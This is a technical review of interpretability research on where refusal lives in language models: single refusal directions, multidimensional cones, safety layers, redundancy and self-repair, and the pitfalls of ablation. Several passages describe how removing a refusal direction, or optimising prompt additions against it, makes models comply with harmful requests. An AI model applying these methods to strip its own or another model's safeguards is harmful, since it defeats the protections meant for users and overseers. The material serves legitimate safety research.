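Das and colleagues treat concentration in fewer directions as a sign of strong alignment, but in Labunets's experiments, the more concentrated refusals were easier to remove. Both findings may hold, because the two studies measure different sets of activations. Still, if a repeated "I'm sorry" can concentrate refusal in fewer directions, a more concentrated spectrum after safety training may partly reflect how repetitive the training answers were.

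## The case that a direction, not a layer, carries refusal

Labunets lowered refusal in OLMo-2 1B by removing one direction from its activations. This result fits the view that a harmful prompt leads to refusal through a direction in the residual stream, or through a subspace spanned by a few directions. On this view, many layers write to that direction or subspace and many read from it, so it belongs to no particular layer.

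Suppose we change the toy model so that layer 3 writes its backup into the slot for $r$, which layer 2 also uses, and the model refuses if $r$ is at least 1. On a harmful prompt, $r$ is still 2 if we ablate layer 2, because layer 3 makes up the shortfall. It is also 2 if we ablate layer 3 instead. But if we set the slot to zero after every layer, the model complies. The slot is therefore necessary for refusal, although neither layer is necessary by itself.

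### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this idea on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, which mark the end of the user's instruction and the start of the model's answer. For each layer $l$ and each of these token positions $i$, they took the difference in means:

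$$r_{l,i} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} h_{l,i}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} h_{l,i}(p)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $S$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h_{l,i}(p)$ is the residual stream on prompt $p$.

A 32-layer model with five template tokens gives 160 candidate vectors. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions and a quick measure of refusal, the log-odds of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept the vector whose removal lowered this measure most on harmful instructions. Adding the vector also had to make refusal of harmless instructions more likely than not, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on them almost unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one near the output might work only by blocking the word "I".

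To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, the researchers set the residual stream's component along it to zero at every layer and token position. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after this change they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is sufficient, the researchers added its vector at the layer it came from, again at every token position, and the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

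Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities, so the intervention was fairly specific to refusal, though not perfectly so. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, topics that a model might also refuse to discuss.

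The evidence that refusal requires this direction is weaker for Llama 2. On another benchmark, after the direction was removed from both models, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but to only 4.4% with it, while Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to almost 80% with or without its system prompt. Llama 2 can apparently follow safety instructions without this direction.

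### What the choice of layer means

Arditi and colleagues took the direction for Llama 3 8B from layer 12 of 32 but removed it at every layer. Their result therefore supports the claim that the direction mediates refusal, but it doesn't show that layer 12 is where the model refuses.

In the modified toy model, zeroing the slot only after layer 2 would fail because layer 3 would fill it again. Removal at every layer prevents this, but it erases every layer's contribution, so we cannot tell which one mattered. Adding the vector at one layer does not isolate that layer's effect either, because the residual stream carries the addition to every later layer.

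The depth of the chosen layer also varies too much between models to indicate a fixed location for refusal. It was about 26% of the way through Llama 2 70B, 65% through Llama 2 13B and 78% through Qwen 72B. In a 32-layer model, the 80% rule excludes six of the ten layers where Das and colleagues looked for the effect of DPO, so the absence of late layers from the results is not evidence against their involvement in refusal.

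*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) distinguishes where researchers estimate a direction from where they apply it, and extends the comparison to networks that are not transformers. Whether the direction controlled refusal depended on where it was estimated, and where it was applied made no difference. A refusal direction from a transformer also worked in a Mamba model, which has no attention layers, after a rotation aligned the two models' activation spaces. Removing it reduced refusal far more than removing a random direction. The transfer was weaker in some other architectures. Still, a direction that works in a model without attention layers can hardly depend on one transformer layer.

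### From one direction to a cone

The difference in means is a simple estimate, and other directions may work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Adding a good direction had to make the model refuse harmless prompts, and removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless ones. The resulting directions affected refusal about as strongly as the difference in means, with milder side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the new direction lowered it only to 51.4.

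They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Starting from $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1 at right angles to one another, they defined a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A cone built from two perpendicular vectors is the wedge between them, and every direction in the wedge should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although more of the sampled directions failed to control refusal as the dimension rose. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

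A five-dimensional cone does not amount to five separate mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other. In the toy model, the slots for $a$ and $r$ are at right angles, but if we erase $a$ after layer 1, layer 2 writes nothing to $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same kind of effect in real models: removing one refusal direction weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter criterion. Let $h_l^{-v}$ be the residual stream after layer $l$ in a run without direction $v$. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

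$$\cos(h_l, u) = \cos(h_l^{-v}, u) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_l, v) = \cos(h_l^{-u}, v)$$

In other words, removing either direction leaves the other just as strongly present throughout the network.

The search found several directions that approximately meet this criterion and still affect refusal, though each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them together had a larger effect than removing any one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. But removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers together did not increase the effect. The vectors from different layers apparently capture much the same thing, as we would expect if layers share a direction.

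The independent directions may still have more in common than the criterion suggests, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them on the same target answers, produced by adding or removing the difference in means. This kind of search might also find directions that the model never uses, like the slot for $b$ in the original toy model. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised additions to harmful prompts to suppress one of the independent directions. The resulting prompts got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. So a prompt can act through that direction, at least when it is optimised to do so.

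### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of requests that call for refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The researchers estimated a direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

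Adding the directions nevertheless had similar effects. The test set held 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% on both kinds of prompt. Rates that high leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ, with one direction making the model stress that it was not human and others producing moral judgments or brief expressions of confusion. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete questions failed to raise refusal, leaving it near 50%.

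The directions differed more when Joad and colleagues removed them. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that a model refused before the removal but not after it.

| Model | Direction from one category | Direction from all 11 categories mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |

A direction computed from a mixture of prompts probably works better because features specific to one category average out while shared features remain, which suggests the categories have a common component. Joad and colleagues also decomposed the directions into features and found a small core of shared features and many specific to one or a few categories.

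The low figures for single categories are puzzling. The direction for general safety refusals is the closest of the 11 to the one Arditi and colleagues found, yet removing it changed only 1.8% of the refusals in Gemma and 14.1% in Llama. Elsewhere, Joad and colleagues write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left refusal rates of 30% to 50% for incomplete or unsupported requests. Both results can be right only if the tests differed in some important way. Joad and colleagues use their interventions to test whether directions are relevant to refusal and do not claim to establish mediation.

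Two kinds of refusal may also act at different depths. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". At layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, the direction that separates harmful from ordinary prompts has a cosine of 0.252 with the direction that separates self-reference from ordinary prompts. The first direction has a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means for harmful prompts, and the second has a cosine of 0.24. That single difference-in-means direction therefore seems to mix components, with harmful content the larger one.

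Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 features aligned with each component. At layer 20, removing the harmful-content features lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 55% and left refusal of self-reference prompts at 100%. Removing the self-reference features lowered refusal of self-reference prompts from 100% to 35% and left refusal of harmful prompts at 95%. They repeated the removal at layers 9 and 31. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they intervened at one layer at a time, so their results provide evidence about whether depth matters. The table shows how much each removal raised compliance with prompts of the same kind, on a scale from 0 to 5.

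| Features removed | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Self-reference | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

They conclude that the self-reference component acts from layer 9 and the harmful-content component from layer 20. The evidence for this is weak. Each prompt set held only 10 to 20 prompts, and the 95% interval for the self-reference effect at layer 20 (−0.15 to 0.55) includes zero. Much of the fall in self-reference refusals at that layer was also a change in style, from formal refusals to evasive answers that disclosed little more. The harmful-content component could begin to act anywhere between layers 10 and 20, since they tested no layer in between.

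Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the harmful-content direction influences wording. When Khindkar and Povarova added it at layer 20 to self-reference prompts, the model still refused, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16.

### Detecting harm and declining the request

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 by comparing two token positions, the last in the instruction and the last in the whole prompt, including the template tokens.

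They examined harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful prompts resembled other harmful prompts, and refused harmless prompts resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the whole prompt, they instead resembled other prompts that the model had accepted or refused, respectively. Activations in the same layers can therefore reflect harmfulness at one token and refusal at another, which a claim about layers alone would not capture.

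The resemblance could also mean that the model changes its estimate of harm between the two tokens. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. They added each direction while the model answered "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

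The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because a direction that favours words of refusal would favour "No" however the model judged the request. The result for harmful requests is more informative, because the correct reply there was "Certainly" and Zhao and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". That direction seems to promote refusing words without making the request seem harmful to the model. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction is only about 0.1.

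The similarity between the harm and refusal directions may change with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (2026) finds them most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for the closely related Llama 3 8B from layer 12, so it may well combine harm and refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) separates refusal from moral judgment in OLMo-3 7B in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal from 25% to zero but barely changed the moral judgment score, which went from 0.73 to 0.75. The base model also had a refusal-like direction, but its cosine similarity to the final model's direction was only 0.155. Like Labunets's results for OLMo-2, this suggests that later training largely built the direction that controls refusal. Representations of moral content were already stable by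 the end of pretraining.

The most detailed evidence for separate stages comes from Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers. Most layers in such a model have many parallel MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the point in the output where the model commits to refusing or complying. The absolute value of the cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. Refused and accepted prompts differed most along the harm direction at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer.

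The raw lengths overstate how late refusal forms, because layer 18 has unusually large activations in general. The two directions also come from different points in the text, which could by itself make them less similar. But Kompella and Mahajan also intervened by adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every token the model generated. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of equal length, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts. When they compared layers, the effect was 93% at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

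Detecting harm can therefore cause refusal even though the two directions are nearly at right angles, just as $a$ leads to $r$ in the toy model. It seems to do so through the generated text, since adding the harm direction in a single pass had no lasting effect on the output. Adding the refusal direction, by contrast, did not reliably produce refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan traced the late part of the refusal process in Sarvam-30B to layer 18, where the experts push towards refusal and attention pushes against it. Halving the attention output there made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, showed the same opposition between a late block of experts and attention. However, they describe the near-right angle between the harm and refusal directions as specific to Sarvam-30B. That model also reasons at length before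 it answers, which may be why refusal takes shape over many tokens.

### Depth as a stage of processing

If directions carry refusal, a layer's number may indicate how far processing has advanced. We could then find the same order of stages in many models without any single layer being responsible for refusal.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, describe such an order. They compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four prompts on matched topics. Each set has one prompt for each kind of refusal and a similar, answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. Matched topics may explain why these values are higher than those of Joad and colleagues. Signals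 specific to one kind of refusal became prominent in the upper layers. Son and colleagues infer that the model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason. The evidence about depth is correlational because it comes from cosines and probes.

Models that use the same layers repeatedly allow a sharper test, because each layer runs at several stages of processing. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, for example, passes the prompt through one stack of layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that after a single loop the model kept 96% of its ability to detect harm but only 16% of its refusal, compared with the full number of loops. After two loops, detection was complete and refusal had reached 78%. Both stages use the same weights, so no difference between layers can explain why refusal comes later. Ordinary transformers may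 divide the work differently, since each of their layers has its own weights and runs only once per token.

Even if a direction running through many layers carries refusal, a single layer can still determine whether a model refuses a particular request. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. A probe at layer 16 identified harmful intent well, with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet for one request to write a fake news report, whether the model refused depended on whether layer 21 ran, even though the probe had already strongly identified the request as harmful.

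## The case that safety is spread out and redundant

The first two views attribute refusal to a few layers or to a direction. On a third view, no layer, set of neurons or subspace is responsible for it alone. This view combines three claims, any of which could be true of a network without the others. Refusal may be spread out, so that many components each contribute a little and removing one lowers refusal only slightly. It may be redundant, so that several components could each produce refusal and removing one changes nothing. It may also be entangled with other abilities, so that no component affects only refusal.

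### Leaving out layer 12

Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction at every layer, so they could not tell whether any particular layer mattered. In July 2026, a researcher repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with two variations. The researcher estimated a separate refusal direction for each of the 32 layers, using 297 harmful prompts that the model refused and 297 harmless ones. In one variation, the researcher removed each layer's direction at that layer. In the other, the researcher did so at every layer except layer 12, where removing a direction at that layer alone had changed the most answers.

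| Direction removed | Layers | Harmful requests no longer refused | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's | all 32 | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own | all 32 | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own | all except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The refusal score is computed from the model's logits, and a lower score means the model is less likely to refuse. The direction from layer 12 lowered the score most when applied everywhere, but skipping layer 12 made no difference. The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

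The experiment shows only that layer 12 is not a necessary place to intervene, and leaves open whether refusal needs what layer 12 computes. Whatever layer 12 writes is still in the residual stream after layer 13, and the refusal directions of neighbouring layers are probably very similar, so removing the direction at layer 13 erases most of it. In the toy model where layers 2 and 3 write to one slot, zeroing that slot after layers 1 and 3 likewise stops the refusal, even though layer 2 wrote the signal.

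The test also had little room to find a difference, because all three versions had practically reached maximum compliance. It covered one model and 100 harmful requests, and it detected refusals by searching for keywords. The few answers it still counted as refusals after the removal of layer 12's direction were in fact compliant; one contained the phrase "cannot be overstated".

### Safety and usefulness in the same weights

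If safety had its own subspace of the weights, changes within that subspace should affect safety more than other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. They then trained the aligned model further, separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random directions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with another model rating harmfulness from 1 to 5.

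| Part of the further training kept | Accuracy after maths training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2.80 |
| Main quarter of the alignment directions | 21% | 3.29 |
| Random quarter of the alignment directions | 16% | 3.11 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 17% | 3.05 |
| All | 36% | 4.07 |

Removing the main alignment directions had a larger effect than removing random ones, but it affected mathematical ability as well as harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to changes in these directions. They also trained models on mathematics data with 20% harmful data mixed in, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting change in the weights. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They found the same pattern in a model whose safety training used only DPO. They repeated the main tests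 on single layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and could not separate safety from general learning in any of the ten layers they tried.

This is good evidence that no layer's weights serve only safety. It is weaker evidence about whether a layer is necessary for refusal, because a layer can be necessary for both refusal and mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace in activations either. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems. This result is compatible with a refusal direction, because their measure compares the directions along which activations vary most. Two sets of prompts can share all of those and still differ clearly along another direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a given model, but dispute that the directions it uses form a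 stable subspace specific to safety.

### Ten datasets, ten regions

Researchers should also find the same safety region whichever harmful prompts they use. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tests four published methods for this by running each with ten datasets. It measures overlap by dividing the number of components found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one.

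For three of the methods, the overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. Removing parameters that also matter for ordinary requests lowered it further. In Llama 2 7B, for example, it fell from 0.29 to 0.18 with one method and from 0.62 to 0.16 with a method that selects neurons. The study concludes that current methods do not find a stable safety region that is independent of the data.

However, an overlap of 0.29 among ten regions is higher than it sounds. If the regions are equally large, between 29% and 80% of each one is common to all ten, depending on how much the remaining parts overlap. Each region in that example held 1% of the parameters, and ten random selections of that size would share almost no parameters. The low values are evidence against a sharply bounded region, but they are compatible with a shared core.

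The fourth method is the search for safety layers by Li, Yao and colleagues. Its first step, which compares activations, found consistent layers with all ten datasets. The second step scales layer weights. The study could not reproduce the results reported for this step, which did not single out a unique set of layers with the three datasets tried. This considerably weakens the case for safety layers, because only the second step intervenes on the model.

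### Different neurons, similar refusals

Even perfect agreement between datasets would not show that a region matters. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* with selectors, which are rules for ranking parts of a network by importance. They ranked rows of weight matrices and then set selected rows to zero. Each row produces one number in a layer's internal computation.

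A good selector should give low ranks to rows that the model can do without. Eswar and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 30% and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. They also compared the rankings obtained from 8 text samples with those from 128. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Selector | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removal |
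|---|---|---|
| Wanda (size of weights and inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable selectors gave low ranks to rows that the model depended on heavily. The other two, which trace the output back to the parts that contributed to it, were less stable but far more accurate. Consistency across datasets, as in the first step of the search for safety layers, is therefore weak evidence of a causal role.

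In a second test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that favour compliance on harmful prompts more than on matched harmless ones. Zeroing these rows should make the model refuse more. After they zeroed the rows selected by the two tracing methods, Llama 3.1 8B refused 82% to 95% of prompts about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing rows selected by mean activation instead lowered refusal of hate prompts from 49% to 12%.

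To check whether the layers alone explained the increase, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of rows in each layer, chosen at random. The table compares refusal rates for rows chosen by relevance propagation with the average rates over three random selections.

| Harmful prompts about | Selected rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
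| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical topics | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal topics | 56% | 0.5% |

Which rows they zeroed mattered much more than how many they zeroed in each layer. A claim that names only layers would miss this.

The two tracing methods also shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows, yet both sets produced refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients tended to select rows in early layers and relevance propagation tended to select rows in late ones, so changes at different depths can make the same model refuse.

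Eswar and colleagues say that they test sufficiency and specificity but not necessity. Their edits show where a change can produce extra refusals, but the unedited model may produce its own refusals elsewhere. The edits were also less specific than the results on matched harmless prompts suggest. On a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points.

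### Self-repair

Removing a layer and checking whether the model still refuses is an unreliable test of whether that layer is necessary, because models can self-repair. McGrath and colleagues saw one layer compensate for the loss of another layer's attention, which they called the Hydra effect. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network and might teach it to cope with losses.

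They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next token. If an earlier layer stops supporting that token, the late layers may reduce its score less, which offsets part of the damage. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda trace this effect to a small number of neurons. They studied single attention heads on general text and found self-repair in the later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and varied between heads.

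Normalisation can also contribute to repair, without any backup component. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size, so removing one contribution can make the others relatively larger.

The best-studied example of backup components comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for writing the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight known backup heads compensated for much of the loss, roughly tripling their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the backups at their normal output, the preference fell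 by a further 0.57.

If ablating a layer doesn't affect refusal, the layer may play no part in it, or another part of the model may have taken over its role. Refusal seems to have such backups. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports redundant features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed.

### Why joint ablations are needed

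To detect a backup, researchers have to remove components together. Let $\Delta_A$ be the fall in refusal after removing component $A$, $\Delta_B$ the fall after removing $B$, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the fall after removing both. The interaction between them is:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

If the interaction is positive, the two removals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For layers 2 and 3 of the original toy model, both separate effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is 1. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

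Gong and colleagues also prove that one-at-a-time tests cannot solve this problem in general. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations and gradients, and removing either one alone can have no effect, so they differ only once the main component is removed.

Testing every combination of layers quickly becomes impractical, since a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs and 4,960 sets of three. Gong and colleagues therefore remove components already known to matter and rank every other component by how much this increases the effect of ablating it. This ranking identified the eight backups in GPT-2 Small with a score of 0.94, where chance is 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the increase was specific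 to the original heads.

The method worked less well in 12 further tests. Its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues did not test refusal. For refusal, the method would also need a reliable starting set, and studies of layers have produced conflicting results about what that set should be.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

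The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), gives a way to compare the options. Take a component whose output along some direction is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt of the opposite kind, with $m$ halfway between them. Replacing the output with $v$ then amounts to a dose of:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

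A dose of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 replaces the output with its value from the opposite prompt. Ahmad and colleagues worked with true and false statements, but the same arithmetic applies to refusal. If a component's output is 5 on a harmful prompt and 3 on its harmless counterpart, a dose of −1 changes the output on the harmful prompt to 3.

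| Ablation on the harmful prompt | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 |
| Mean, over equally many harmful and harmless prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Resample, from a harmless prompt | 3 | −1 |
| Resample, from a harmful prompt with the same output | 5 | 1 |

Zero ablation pushes the output here four times as far from the midpoint as either prompt does, so it is not a neutral choice. Applied to a whole layer, it also removes everything the layer adds for purposes other than refusal. Mean ablation keeps the layer's average contribution, but that average may depend on the mix of prompts and may not resemble the output on any real prompt. Resample ablation uses the layer's actual output on another prompt, but if that prompt is also harmful, it may remove nothing that matters for refusal. Two studies of the same layer could therefore reach different conclusions only because they replaced its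 output differently.

Ahmad and colleagues also question whether self-repair requires a backup that switches on. In four chat models, they changed the output of one or two neurons that were important for judging statements and measured how 81 later components responded. The contributions of 68 components shifted roughly in proportion to the change in the neurons' output, 52 of them in the opposite direction. These opposing components typically already counteracted the neurons in the intact model, so weakening the neurons also weakened the opposition, which looked like repair.

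The backups in GPT-2 Small were also partly active before the ablation, when they already contributed 0.57. Ahmad and colleagues tested the chat models on only one task, at a single token, so refusal may work differently. If it works the same way, the amount of self-repair a study finds will depend on how much the study ablates.

### Large effects from broken models

A large effect can be as misleading as a null result, because a keyword test may count gibberish as compliance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text. Removing the 500 directions at layer 12 that best distinguished harmful from safe text lowered refusal by 27 percentage points, but it also raised perplexity by 1,083%. They attribute the drop in refusal to damage to the model. Removing 500 random directions lowered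 refusal by 12 points. Removing only the five directions that best distinguished harmful from safe text lowered it by 5 points and left perplexity almost unchanged.

Disabling whole layers, particularly early ones, carries the same risk, because every later layer depends on their output. Damage is less likely to explain a rise in refusal. In Eswar and colleagues' experiments on medical and legal prompts, zeroing about 10% of the rows badly damaged the model's general abilities, yet the model refused almost no prompts when the rows were chosen at random.

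### Do backups rule out localisation?

Li, Zhang and colleagues used repeated ablation to search for safety neurons in ten vision-language models. They used a probe to find neurons whose activity differed between refused harmful requests and answered safe ones. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests and kept the candidates for which this lowered refusal significantly more than it did for 300 control neurons. After silencing all the neurons they had found, they repeated the search, for three rounds in all.

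The first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons in the final set. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Some neurons found in later rounds may have narrowly missed the first round's threshold rather than acted as backups, but the first round alone clearly missed many neurons that affect refusal.

The final sets were nevertheless small, with 48 to 130 neurons per model and an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. In the five models whose layers Li, Zhang and colleagues plot, most of these neurons were in the MLPs of a narrow band of middle layers. Silencing the full set lowered refusal of harmful text requests by 43 percentage points on average and raised perplexity by at most 7.4%.

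Researchers who locate safety in a few layers can use this result to defend their view, because redundancy alone is not evidence that a behaviour is spread throughout a network. If a few neighbouring layers back one another up, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though refusal still depends on that small group. Similarly, the main heads and their backups in GPT-2 Small make up only 11 of its 144 heads.

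This reply is correct, but it changes the claim to say that refusal depends on a group of layers. If so, removing the whole group should stop refusal, while removing an equally large group elsewhere should not. The neuron results meet the first condition only in some models. Silencing the neurons lowered refusal from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B, even after three rounds of searching. In some models, the neurons also seemed to control standard refusal phrases more than the decision to refuse.

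The test is harder to run on whole layers. The group removed must be large enough to include the backups, but removing more layers is more likely to break the model.

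## Does a measure that moves with behaviour show a cause?

Geometric measures are appealing partly because comparing two checkpoints cannot damage either model. Das and colleagues found that the geometry of the last layers changed after preference training, and that models with higher SPINAL scores complied with fewer harmful requests. These findings don't show that those layers produce refusal, because training might have changed the geometry and the behaviour separately, and the two would still move together.

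### Training as a common cause

Let $T$ be 0 for a base model and 1 for a trained one. Let $G$ be a geometric measure of some layer and $R$ the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests. In the simplest linear version:

$$G = aT + u, \qquad R = bT + cG + v$$

Here $a$ is the effect of training on the geometry, $b$ is its effect on refusal by every route that bypasses the geometry, and $c$ is the effect of the geometry itself. All other differences between models go into $u$ and $v$. If these are unrelated to training and to each other, the covariance of geometry and refusal is:

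$$\mathrm{Cov}(G, R) = ab\,\mathrm{Var}(T) + c\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

Only $c$ matters for the claim that the layer produces refusal. Even if $c$ is zero, the first term makes geometry and refusal move together whenever training affects both. For example, suppose the toy model had a fourth layer that sets the tone of the answer, and training changed this layer too. In every trained model, the layer's geometry would shift and refusal would increase, even though the layer doesn't affect refusal.

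Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Here, an experiment that changes $G$ and leaves the rest of the training in place serves as the magnet, because refusal then changes only through $c$.

Without such an experiment, the next best option is to compare models with the same value of $T$, either only base models or only trained models, so that the first term disappears. A correlation that remains is better evidence for $c$, although $u$ and $v$ may still be related, for instance if one developer's models differ from the others in both geometry and caution.

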